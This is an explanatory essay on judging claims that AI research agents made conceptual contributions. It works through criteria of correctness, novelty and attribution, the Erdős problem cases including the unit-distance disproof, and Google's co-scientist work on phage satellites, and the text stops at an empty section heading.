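# Judging claims that AI research agents made conceptual contributions

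## What a claim of AI discovery has to show

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research on its own, such as searching the literature, proposing a hypothesis, testing it and writing up the result. Companies and university groups now credit these systems with new hypotheses, experimental designs and mathematical proofs. Other researchers have disputed many of these claims on the grounds that the idea was already in print, that the announcement left out work the result relied on, or that nobody outside the laboratory could tell where the idea had come from. AI research is usually dated from the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, whose proposal listed creativity, invention and discovery among its aims, as the philosopher Margaret Boden noted in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009).

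Most of the disputes concern ideas more than answers. A conceptual contribution is a new question, definition, framing, connection or approach that others can use, as distinct from a result reached by known means. Two examples come from Boden. August Kekulé gave chemists a new framing when he described benzene as a ring, because they had thought of organic molecules as strings of carbon atoms, and the ring opened up aromatic chemistry. William Harvey made a new connection when he described the heart as a pump. A sum that the philosopher Eamon Duede works through in *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* shows how a routine result differs. A computer can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time until it reaches 5,050. Carl Friedrich Gauss got the same total by pairing the ends, 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives fifty pairs of 101. Other people can use the pairing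 because it yields the formula n(n + 1)/2 for any n, while the computer's addition yields only the one total.

RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) contains a rough test for a conceptual idea, which is that a person who hears it put into words understands something and can go on to further ideas from there. A discovery can be large and still fail this test. Mario Krenn and Heather Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, give an example from Krenn's own work on automated experiment design. Hundreds of researchers had refined gravitational-wave detectors over twenty or thirty years when an AI search found more than a dozen designs that are more sensitive, at least in theory. Physicists can compute how each design performs, but after half a year of analysis Krenn and his colleagues could not explain why the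 designs work. Krenn and Champion hold that any machine design that beats the human ones must contain new ideas. That may be right, but the field has no new concept until someone extracts those ideas.

### Five questions in one announcement

When OpenAI released its models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, said top scientists were reporting that they produced "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". The phrase is typical of the genre. It makes several claims at once, and any of them could be false while the others are true. Five questions need separate answers:

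- Is it correct? The proof holds, the experiment replicates, the program does what its description promises.
- Is it new? Nobody had the idea before, under this name or another.
- Does it matter? People in the field wanted the answer, or can do something with it.
- Did the model produce it? The idea came from the system and not from the person who wrote the prompt, picked one output out of two hundred or repaired the argument afterwards.
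- Did the model derive it without having met it? Neither the answer nor a strong hint of it was in the training data, the prompt or the documents that the system retrieved.

In mathematics, a computer can now mostly settle whether a result is correct. When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step and confirm that the theorem as stated follows from the stated axioms and definitions. This check doesn't show whether the formal statement captures the problem people cared about, whether the theorem or its main idea was already known, whether the theorem matters, or whose idea it was.

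Importance is harder to judge. As the RAND commentary points out, correct findings are easy to produce, because anyone can reach an unpublished conclusion by linking several well-known facts in a short logical chain. Finding a conclusion that other researchers care about is difficult, and their judgment depends partly on taste and fashion.

The last two questions on the list are easy to confuse. A model that writes out a known proof from memory, with no human help, has produced the text without deriving the proof.

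The answers can differ. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to improve its forecast of daily admissions, and the agent proposes a method it calls "residual echo". The method calculates today's error, which is the actual count minus the forecast, and adds a fixed share of it to today's forecast to get tomorrow's. With a share of 0.3, a forecast of 100 and an actual count of 120, the next forecast is 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 106. On last year's records, the method is more accurate than the hospital's old method of using the previous day's count as the forecast, and a press release credits the agent with a new principle of forecasting.

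The rule does what the agent reported, so the claim is correct. The principle is not new, because it is simple exponential smoothing, which forecasters have used since the 1950s. A keyword search for "residual echo" would not reveal this, since that name is new. The principle matters to the hospital but not to the science of forecasting. The agent produced the idea if the logs show that the staff asked only for a better forecast, but mostly did not if somebody typed "try feeding the error back in". Its training data almost certainly included the method, since any large collection of web text contains explanations of it. The remaining result is the routine finding that a standard method suits this hospital, which could well be new and worth having.

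### Who supplied what

Duede analyses two cases from mathematics that show how much the model's share can vary. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They showed that every map of the relevant kind must contain at least one arrangement from a finite list, and that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest counterexample. A computer checked the second part. Appel and Haken devised the entire plan, and in principle an extremely patient person could have done the computer's share by hand.

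One target of FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, was the cap set problem. The goal is to find the largest set of points, in a grid where each coordinate takes three values, such that no three distinct points sum to zero modulo 3. The researchers wrote a program with one function missing, and a scorer that checked the constraint and counted the points. A language model with extra training on computer code, but not on mathematics, wrote the missing function, which ranked points by how desirable it was to include them. For about a million rounds, the system put the best programs back into the prompt and asked the model to improve on them. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the best known set had 496. Only the scorer contained any of the mathematics, and Duede concludes that mathematicians got a result they valued without anyone exercising mathematical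 creativity to find it.

Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that the system counts as the discoverer. Their example is another FunSearch result, on packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A standard rule puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least room. The rule that FunSearch evolved packs items tightly, but not so tightly that it leaves small spaces no later item will fit. A reader can understand and use that description, so this result does contain an idea in RAND's sense. Duede and Friedman define discovery as revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge, and they argue that the system bridged one.

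Duede and Friedman answer two objections. The philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini holds that a finding counts as a discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field. They cite Jocelyn Bell Burnell as a counterexample. As a second-year doctoral student in 1967, she noticed an odd recurring trace on a radio telescope's chart and could not explain it, yet she is generally agreed to have discovered the pulsar. Some scientists they spoke to objected instead that a discoverer needs standing in the scientific community. Duede and Friedman grant that today's systems mostly lack it, but regard this as a social fact that could change. They do not want AI systems to receive prizes, and the rules for authorship are a separate question.

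Duede and Friedman's positive case is weaker than their replies. It relies on the claim that the human researchers could not have reached the packing rule alone, but astronomers could not have found pulsars without a telescope either, and we don't credit the telescope with the discovery. Duede and Friedman exclude calculators because they only speed up solutions people could already reach in principle. It is not obvious whether a million rounds of guessing and scoring do more than that. Someone who has to judge a claim can leave this question open and ask who chose the problem, who wrote the scorer, who wrote the rule, and who noticed that the rule was good.

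### New to the model and new in history

Boden's work on creativity provides the standard terms for describing newness. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is valuable and new to the person who came up with it, even if others had it earlier. A P-creative idea is also historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody had it before.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves credit for imagination even though Shakespeare had the idea first. She would deserve less, Boden adds, if an adult had been discussing the topic with her, encouraging figures of speech and mentioning one or more of the key ideas. A user's prompts can give a research agent the same kind of help, and the agent, unlike the girl, has very probably been trained on the earlier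 work.

H-creative ideas are a subset of P-creative ones, so proof that an idea is new in history would also prove that the model had not met it. In practice nobody has such proof, because a literature search can show at most that the idea was not published in the places searched. An unpublished idea can still reach a model through a prompt, a draft or a conversation, so a search that finds nothing does not settle where the idea came from.

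If the search does find an earlier paper, the sociologist Robert Merton's work is a reason for some caution before concluding that the model copied it. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, collected what was known about "multiples", discoveries that several scientists make independently, at the same time or years apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 of them by 1922. Merton took them as a sign that discoveries become nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that seem to have happened only once. According to *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026), critics reply that this does not explain the discoveries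 that really were made only once, or the education, focus and passion of the people who made them.

Merton himself put a condition on the word "inevitable". Records show who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Getting to a result first, which AI systems are often praised for, therefore doesn't show that people would have missed it. Even if people would have found it eventually, we don't know how soon.

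Anyone who claims that a language model rediscovered something independently has to show that the model had no access to the earlier version. The presumption is against independence because the model has trained on a large part of the scientific literature. With human scientists, historians can often establish independence from letters and notebooks. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his findings unpublished, and later scientists rediscovered them without access to his papers.

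Merton saw that even a plain rediscovery can be useful, because new findings often go unnoticed and a second announcement makes the field more likely to take in the idea. Priority still belongs to the earlier author. Merton also observed that few scientists stay calm when they learn that their hard-won work is "only" a rediscovery, and the earlier author is likely to be just as upset when a company announces that its model has found the same thing.

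### Two tests from patent law

Patent examiners use two tests to judge whether an invention is new enough to patent, novelty and non-obviousness. A claim fails the novelty test if any single earlier source contains all of it. For non-obviousness, the examiner may combine sources, and asks whether a person with ordinary skill in the field would have found it obvious to put them together. Boden mentions an AI program from the early 1980s that met this standard. It designed a three-dimensional silicon chip and won a patent for it, which required that the design not be "obvious to a person skilled in the art".

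The hospital's "residual echo" is not novel, because one textbook contains the entire method. If the agent had instead combined exponential smoothing with a correction for public holidays from another paper, and no earlier source had both, the combination would be novel. It would probably still fail for being obvious, because forecasters routinely add such corrections.

Critics of AI discoveries often make two complaints together, that the result was already known and that it was obvious, but the two need different evidence. A single document, such as a 1987 paper containing the result, is enough to show that it was already known. Showing that anyone who had read two particular papers would have taken the same step requires a judgment about what skilled people would have done, and hindsight distorts that judgment. Krenn and Champion note that a discovery can look obvious afterwards even though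 everyone overlooked it for a long time. If two papers were both available in a small, active field for twenty years and nobody combined them, that is some evidence that the step was not obvious, though it may only mean that nobody cared.

The patent analogy has limits. A theorem as such is not patentable, and an examiner compares the claim with the prior art whether or not the inventor had read any of it. The two tests therefore concern historical novelty and can't establish what the model had already encountered.

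### Whether recombination counts

The most general objection to AI discoveries would make all this case-by-case work unnecessary. It holds that language models only recombine what people have already written, and that recombination is not a conceptual contribution. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A conceptual contribution must contain an idea that was not in earlier work.
2. A language model assembles everything it puts out from its training data, its prompt and the documents it retrieves.
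3. Putting existing ideas together does not add an idea.
4. Therefore nothing that a language model puts out is a conceptual contribution.

The first premise is close to a definition. The claim about assembly is plausible for parts such as words, techniques and lemmas, and the argument needs no more than that if the third premise is true. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, and Harvey is a counterexample to it. Hearts and pumps were both familiar, but neither concept contained the idea that the heart is a kind of pump, and physiologists could use that idea. Boden calls this combinational creativity, one of three forms alongside exploring an accepted style of thought and transforming it. In her view, most historically new work by professional scientists is exploration, and even Crick and Watson spent most of their time on it. A standard that excludes everything made from existing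 materials would exclude nearly all of human science.

Defenders of the argument could fall back on reserving "conceptual" for transformations like Kekulé's ring. That is consistent, but it would also exclude Harvey. Boden also concedes that no sharp line separates exploring a style from transforming it, since even the smallest change to the rules permits something that was impossible before.

The reply from human practice shows only that a recombination can be a conceptual contribution, not that any particular one is. A computer can pair up ideas indefinitely, as Boden says, but nearly all the pairs will be worthless. A combination is worth keeping only if an intelligible link connects its parts. The third premise should therefore be roughly that a combination adds an idea when it rests on a link that earlier work did not supply and that a skilled person would not readily have seen. This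 test is close to non-obviousness, and it has to be applied to each claim on its own evidence. OpenAI's result on non-sofic groups is an example.

In 2009 Boden expected combination to be the hardest of the three forms for machines, because they lacked an adult's store of associations. Machines have since been trained on a large share of everything people have written, so that reason is now much weaker.

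The published argument closest to the recombination argument is about machine learning in general. Champion reconstructs it in *Strong Novelty Regained* in order to reject it. The argument defines strong novelty as a change in how scientists conceptualise a phenomenon, and holds that a model designed around people's existing concepts will not change those concepts much. The philosopher Emanuele Ratti had distinguished three grades of novelty: adding a model to an existing family, revising the family, and changing the background concepts themselves. Ratti concluded that machine learning reaches only the weakest grade in molecular biology and genomics.

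Champion disputes both steps. Using a concept to label data does not mean that anyone understands what it labels. Seismologists trained a neural network on the locations of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Both are ordinary categories, but the seismologists did not understand the relation between them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.849, against 0.583 for existing theory. The researchers then used its predictions to find three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all of the variation in those predictions. Champion also denies that conceptual change is the only strong kind of novelty. An outcome can overturn what experts believed about the usefulness of an idea, reduce their uncertainty where it was extreme, or make them aware of a true proposition they had never considered. It can also come from data with little help from the theory under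 investigation. On this account, work that enlarges a theory is not automatically weaker than work that changes its concepts.

This standard is more generous than Ratti's and seems better for judging importance. It was not designed to settle who deserves the credit, because Champion assesses outcomes, including those that people and machines produce together.

One of Champion's cases shows the difference. In 2017 Krenn and colleagues reported on a search program that assembled optical components to produce entangled photons. They had allowed it two crystals, each of which they thought could produce three-dimensional entanglement, so they expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found an arrangement with ten. The extra dimension came from a technique that physicists had described in 1991 and used in imaging and spectroscopy, but never for this purpose. The program contributed nothing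 according to the recombination argument, but the outcome was strongly novel by Champion's standard because specialists had thought it impossible. It also led to a concept, "entanglement by path identity", that carried over to other experiments, though it was the physicists who formulated the concept, after studying the arrangement until they saw why it worked.

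## The Erdős problems, from rediscovered solutions to a new disproof

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed his problems in more than 1,500 papers and many letters, often offering a cash prize for a solution. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them in 2023 because he had trouble remembering which ones people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), he put the list online for his own convenience and half expected nobody else to use it. By the end of October 2025 it contained 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked "open". Over the following months, AI companies began to use it to test their models.

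### The claim of October 2025

That month Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that the company's model GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open", with partial progress on eleven more. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Weil's "previously unsolved" was a stronger claim than Sellke's "listed as open", and most readers took "found" to mean "worked out" when it meant "located".

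Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers he didn't know about that solved the problems. He explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally is unaware of a paper with the solution (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. The Decoder more strongly criticised Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, who had known what GPT-5 did and still used the phrase "found solutions".

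Nobody disputed that the solutions were correct, but the model had found them in the literature rather than derived them. The search was still useful. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney list the ten problems with published solutions, plus ten others on which the literature contained notable partial progress. They add that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on Erdős problems that were already solved. Such solutions are hard to find by keyword because terminology varies and an author may not know that a lemma answers one of Erdős's questions. Scientific American described one solution that took up only a few lines in a German paper from the 1960s. Bloom praised the model's literature search and saw no need to describe it as anything else.

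The same mistake soon happened again. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI proof of problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human had. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, said he had now made it twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder. By 4 January 2026 he and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to get a proof of problem 728, which concerns divisibility. Quanta Magazine reports that nobody could find an earlier proof of that problem.

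### Tao's log

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, set up a public wiki to keep track of such cases. In a post that January, Tao sorted the recent solutions into four rough levels:

1. An AI system solves the problem alone. The proof is short and mostly follows a standard technique, and in many cases somebody later finds a very similar published result.
2. An AI system modifies an existing solution, for example by extending a partial one to the full problem.
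3. People and AI tools work together, with the tools supplying crucial calculations or the proofs of key steps, and reach a moderately complicated new solution.
4. People write a difficult research paper by mostly traditional means and use AI for secondary tasks such as code, references and pictures.

Tao observed that the more of the work the AI did, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. The levels separate how much the AI did from how new the result was, which Weil's post had conflated.

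*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work on formal mathematics, describes the log as an observational record of mixed activity rather than a test with a fixed set of problems. People add whatever they happened to try, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. A problem can also have several entries, so the totals may count it more than once.

### Seven hundred problems, four new solutions

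A team led by Google DeepMind supplied a missing figure, the number of problems attempted. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe a week in December 2025 when they ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Aletheia writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, and a second component checks the argument and rejects what looks wrong before people take over.

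| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Marked "open" on Bloom's site | 700 |
| Aletheia's own checker judged the answer potentially correct | 212 |
| Mathematicians, mostly not specialists in the topic, did a quick screening | 27 |
| Specialists found the answer correct and true to what Erdős meant | 13 |
| Nobody found an earlier solution | 4 |

The mathematicians left 12 of the 212 answers ungraded as ambiguous. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Fifty of those 63 solved the problem under an interpretation that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Sometimes the website or Erdős had misstated the problem, but more often Aletheia had used the wrong one of two legitimate definitions. Nobody knows how many good solutions were among the 488 that the automatic checker rejected.

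The last step, from 13 to 4, took the longest. For five of the nine problems that dropped out, Aletheia had itself reported that a solution was in print. For the other four, it wrote a correct solution, and people later found an earlier one in the literature. One of these, problem 1089, was answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed not to realise they had solved an Erdős problem. Another, problem 397, was a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

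The team once counted nine solutions as new. That number fell during their own search, again when outside experts saw a draft, and again after publication, each time because earlier solutions turned up in the literature. None of the reductions came from an error in a proof. *From Solvers to Research* still gives five new solutions and eight old ones, presumably from an earlier version. Feng and colleagues call their classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty", and think it plausible that people found even the remaining solutions years ago and didn't bother to publish them.

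They say that none of the four would amount to a research paper by itself, and that problem 652 follows immediately from known results. They tentatively rate problem 1051 higher, as slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest. Problem 728, the success from January, also looks less original in their account. Barreto, by then a co-author, stressed that its argument closely follows earlier human work, apparently by the number theorist Carl Pomerance, which suggests that a new result can be reached without a new idea.

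The team calls the four solutions that people later found in print "independent rediscoveries", which is more than the evidence supports. They read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not copied a published solution directly. They concede that it could still have absorbed a solution in training, or from an intermediate source, and reproduced it without attribution, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". The logs cannot rule this out because they don't record what Aletheia retained from training. Formal verification cannot rule it out either, because it tests only correctness.

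Comparing dates can help a little. The research group Epoch AI (2026) built a benchmark from 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and 17 of them had solutions by late October. The latest published knowledge cutoff among the models it had tested was June, before any of those solutions existed, so none of those models could have learned them in training. This check would still miss an overlooked older solution, like the 1977 paper on problem 333.

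### What the unit-distance conjecture says

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had settled one of ten Erdős problems on a list that Bloom had published on 16 April. Bloom thought some people had wrongly concluded that all Erdős problems were trivial, and the ten he listed certainly were not. By early 2026, it had been easy to believe that AI could solve only the problems that nobody had seriously tried.

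In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős showed that rescaling the grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this count grows only slightly faster than a constant times n. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the exponent must always approach 1. The best proven upper bound, n^(4/3), has stood since 1984. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

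The model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances. The original proof does not give a value for δ. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine outside mathematicians simplified the proof and obtained a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, sharpened every step and reached 0.014. That is still small, since n^0.014 only reaches 25 when n is about 10^100, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed δ above zero.

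### How the construction works

Erdős's grid gives many unit distances because some integers are the sum of two squares in more than one way. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight points at distance √65 from any point well inside a large grid, counting swaps and changes of sign. Each such point therefore has 16 others at that distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances, which gives about 8n pairs instead of 2n.

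The two sums come from factoring. In the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives 4 + 7i or 8 − i, depending on the choice. Each additional prime that splits like this doubles the number of directions. But the gain fades because each new prime is larger than the last, so the chosen distance grows quickly and the grid has to grow with it.

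The new proof gets many choices from primes that stay the same size. The simplified version by Alon and colleagues goes roughly as follows.

1. Replace the Gaussian integers with the integers of a much larger number field, a system made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. Each number in the field has f complex coordinates, where the Gaussian integers have one. The field's integers form a lattice, a regular grid in a space of f complex dimensions.
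2. Choose the field so that one ordinary prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of factors. A single prime now supplies f separate choices, where it supplied one before.
3. Turn the choices into steps of length 1. The factors are "ideals", which need not correspond to actual numbers, but they fall into a finite number of classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class does correspond to a number. Dividing that number by its complex conjugate gives a number of absolute value 1, as (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5 does in the Gaussian case. If there are far more combinations of factors than classes, many combinations must share a class (the pigeonhole principle), so there are many such steps. In the type of field used here, a step that has length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them.
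4. Take a suitably fine copy of the lattice, keep the points in a bounded region, and record only one coordinate of each. That coordinate is a complex number, hence a point in the plane. Any two points that differ by one of the steps are exactly distance 1 apart.
5. Let f grow. The number of points grows at most like A^f and the number of unit distances at least like B^f, with B larger than A. The second quantity is therefore at least the first raised to the power log B/log A, a fixed exponent greater than 1.

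For B to stay larger than A as f increases, the number of classes and the spacing of the lattice must not grow too fast, and 101 must keep splitting in the fields. In 1964, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of fields that can meet these conditions.

The model's own version was a little more complicated, using several primes where one is enough and towers built from cubic fields where quadratic fields are enough. Will Sawin, one of the nine, suggested the single prime after reading the proof, and his co-author Victor Wang suggested the simpler towers.

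### Known parts, new combination

Most of the parts of the new proof were already in print. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had published a similar pigeonhole argument in 2007, though they needed only one number from it and the new proof needs many. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof requires. Coding theorists had been building lattices from such towers since the 1980s. Alon and colleagues write that even the idea of using number fields against the conjecture was "not altogether new".

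They identify two things as new, letting the number of dimensions go to infinity in a problem about the plane and the two lemmas that make this work, which correspond to steps 3 to 5. A high-dimensional lattice is a natural thing to try for codes and sphere packings, which are high-dimensional subjects, but nothing about points in the plane suggests one.

Sawin explains why a number theorist could have started on this approach and abandoned it. The natural generalisation of Erdős's grid is to fix one larger field and take more and more of its integers. He shows that this gives Erdős's bound again, whichever field one picks. The calculation therefore gives no sign that a larger field helps, and no reason to try a sequence of them.

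### Where the nine mathematicians disagree

All nine were impressed. If a human had written the paper, Timothy Gowers would have recommended it "without any hesitation" to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. The nine disagree about how original the idea was.

Arul Shankar gives the model the most credit. He thinks the proof shows that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. He read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, and noticed that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, although nearly every expert believed the conjecture. The model quickly tried a wide range of approaches and became methodical once it reached the crucial one.

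Melanie Matchett Wood is the most sceptical in Alon and colleagues' paper, though she finds the argument beautiful. She believes the same nine people would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one and they had spent as much time on it as they later spent on the AI's proof. She grants that nobody would have had a reason to assemble them without that proof.

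Gowers tries to measure the proof's difficulty by asking how short a list of hints would let an expert reconstruct it. His list starts with "look for a counterexample", then "take the best known construction and generalize it", and then a hint from Sawin about fields of increasing degree. An expert might need more hints, but Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, though he calls this wild speculation. He thinks it would be much shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2015 proof on a related Erdős problem, which needed several surprising ideas. This guess is also why he felt relief on learning that the model had disproved the conjecture, having first misheard that it had proved it.

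The best evidence on whether the step was obvious comes from Jacob Tsimerman, who once looked for a counterexample using families of number fields of bounded degree and got nowhere. He thought of increasing the degree but found it a "very scary" thing to attempt, with too many settings to get right at once. He warns that it is always tempting to look at a finished proof and "declare it obvious after the fact". Wood's imagined team would have started with Gowers's first hint, which would have helped a great deal because hardly anyone doubted the conjecture. Her argument shows that people could have found the proof, but not that a skilled person would readily have seen the step, and Tsimerman's experience suggests otherwise.

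Bloom takes a position between the two. He calls the construction a natural but "highly non-trivial" generalisation of Erdős's grid, and attributes the delay in finding it to an unlikely combination of requirements. Somebody had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture despite Erdős's repeated opinion, believe that other number fields were worth trying, and know enough class field theory to see that existing results would complete the proof. The model met all four requirements. Bloom also asks whether the proof teaches anything new about the problem, and answers with "a moderated yes". He thinks it shows that number theory is far more useful to discrete geometry than people suspected, but provides no new geometric tool of the kind a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

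The connection is a conceptual contribution, and not only an answer, because other people could use it. Quanta Magazine reports that soon afterwards Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about how slowly the sums and products of a set of real numbers can both grow.

### Who checked, when, and against what

In October 2025, the evidence that the ten problems were unsolved was a label on Bloom's website, which reflected only what he had read. Bloom himself corrected the claim after OpenAI staff had publicized it. In May 2026, the proof was checked before it was announced. Lijie Chen ran the model at OpenAI, and Sellke and Sawhney, who had both worked on the earlier literature search, verified the proof. They then asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the theory of Golod–Shafarevich towers. The nine mathematicians'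 paper, which Bloom co-wrote, came out on the same day as the proof.

The nine also compared the proof with a much wider range of earlier work, including number theory, coding theory and sphere packing, and traced its parts separately. They had more than a database entry as evidence that the conjecture was still open. Noga Alon, who had heard Erdős lecture on the problem many times, thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. A published solution was therefore very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, whereas the answer to problem 1089 went unnoticed in a 1981 paper for decades. The check was more reliable partly because the problem was famous, and a careful check on an obscure problem would still leave more doubt.

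OpenAI chose the reviewers, who knew they were judging an AI's work. The announcement describes the unit-distance problem as one of "a collection of Erdős problems" on which the company tested the model, but does not give the size of the collection. Wood makes the related point that one success does not show how often AI systems have offered wrong proofs. The proof's only listed author is OpenAI, as the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted, so no named person is responsible for its references. Wood objects that the AI's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier ideas. She writes that readers would assume a human author had not known the earlier work, but cannot assume this of a model that is "in some sense 'familiar'" with all of it. The nine outside mathematicians supplied much of the missing history.

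## Google's AI co-scientist and the gene-transfer hypothesis

The team that ran Aletheia on the Erdős problems could not rule out that the agent's training data contained a published solution. A microbiology test in early 2025 seemed to avoid this problem, because nobody had published the answer. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, had found by experiment how certain pieces of DNA move from one species of bacteria to another. Before sharing the result, they gave the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a research agent that generates hypotheses. It returned its suggestions after two days, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*, and one of them was correct. Penadés asked Google whether the system had access to his research, and the company said it did not.

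### How the co-scientist works

The co-scientist is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models, each with its own job. Meares (2026), in *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*, describes three phases, in which the agents generate ideas, debate them and then improve them. In more detail, the process runs like this:

1. A researcher types in a question, with whatever background seems useful.
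2. Some agents search the literature and propose hypotheses along many different lines.
3. Another agent acts as a peer reviewer and criticises each proposal.
4. A ranking agent runs a tournament. It compares two hypotheses at a time, often by simulating a debate between scientists, and picks a winner. The winner gains rating points and the loser drops some, under the Elo system that chess players use, so a win over a highly rated rival counts for more.
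5. Further agents combine, simplify or repair the best hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament in their turn.

The researcher gets a ranked list of hypotheses at the end. The ratings record how often a language model preferred one hypothesis to another. They don't use experimental results, so first place is not evidence that a hypothesis is true. The ranking still matters when someone compares the list with a known answer, because a match in first place is less likely to be luck than a match further down.

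### Phages, satellites and borrowed tails

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. Many phages have a head, or capsid, which is a protein shell with the DNA inside, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail can attach only to certain molecules on a cell's surface, so most phages can infect only one species, or a few strains of it.

A phage satellite is a stretch of DNA that sits in a bacterium's chromosome and cannot make a complete virus particle by itself. When a "helper" phage becomes active in the same cell, the satellite copies itself and uses the phage's proteins to travel to other cells. Satellites can carry genes for toxins and antibiotic resistance, so their spread matters to medicine as well as biology.

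Penadés's group had found a family of satellites that need unusually little help from a helper phage. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023) showed that these satellites, called cf-PICIs, build their own small capsids and pack their own DNA into them. The satellite still spread when the researchers disabled the helper phage's capsid gene, but it stopped spreading when they disabled the phage's tail genes.

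A tail normally limits a particle to one species, so it was unclear how cf-PICIs had ended up in bacteria that are only distantly related. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of them occurs almost unchanged in seven species from five genera, and gives the group's explanation.

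He and colleagues worked with a strain of *Klebsiella pneumoniae* whose resident phage activates the satellite but makes the wrong type of tail for it. When they triggered the phage with a drug, the cells burst and released capsids that were full of satellite DNA but had no tails, so they could not infect anything. The researchers then added loose tails from HK022, a phage of *E. coli*, and the satellite entered *E. coli* at about 23 million transfers per millilitre. With no added tails, or with tails from another *E. coli* phage called HK106, they detected no transfer. Transfer also happened without the drug when they grew the *Klebsiella* strain together with *E. coli* that carried HK022. Phages make more tails than they use, and the satellite's capsids attach to the spare tails outside the cell.

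### What the system had been given

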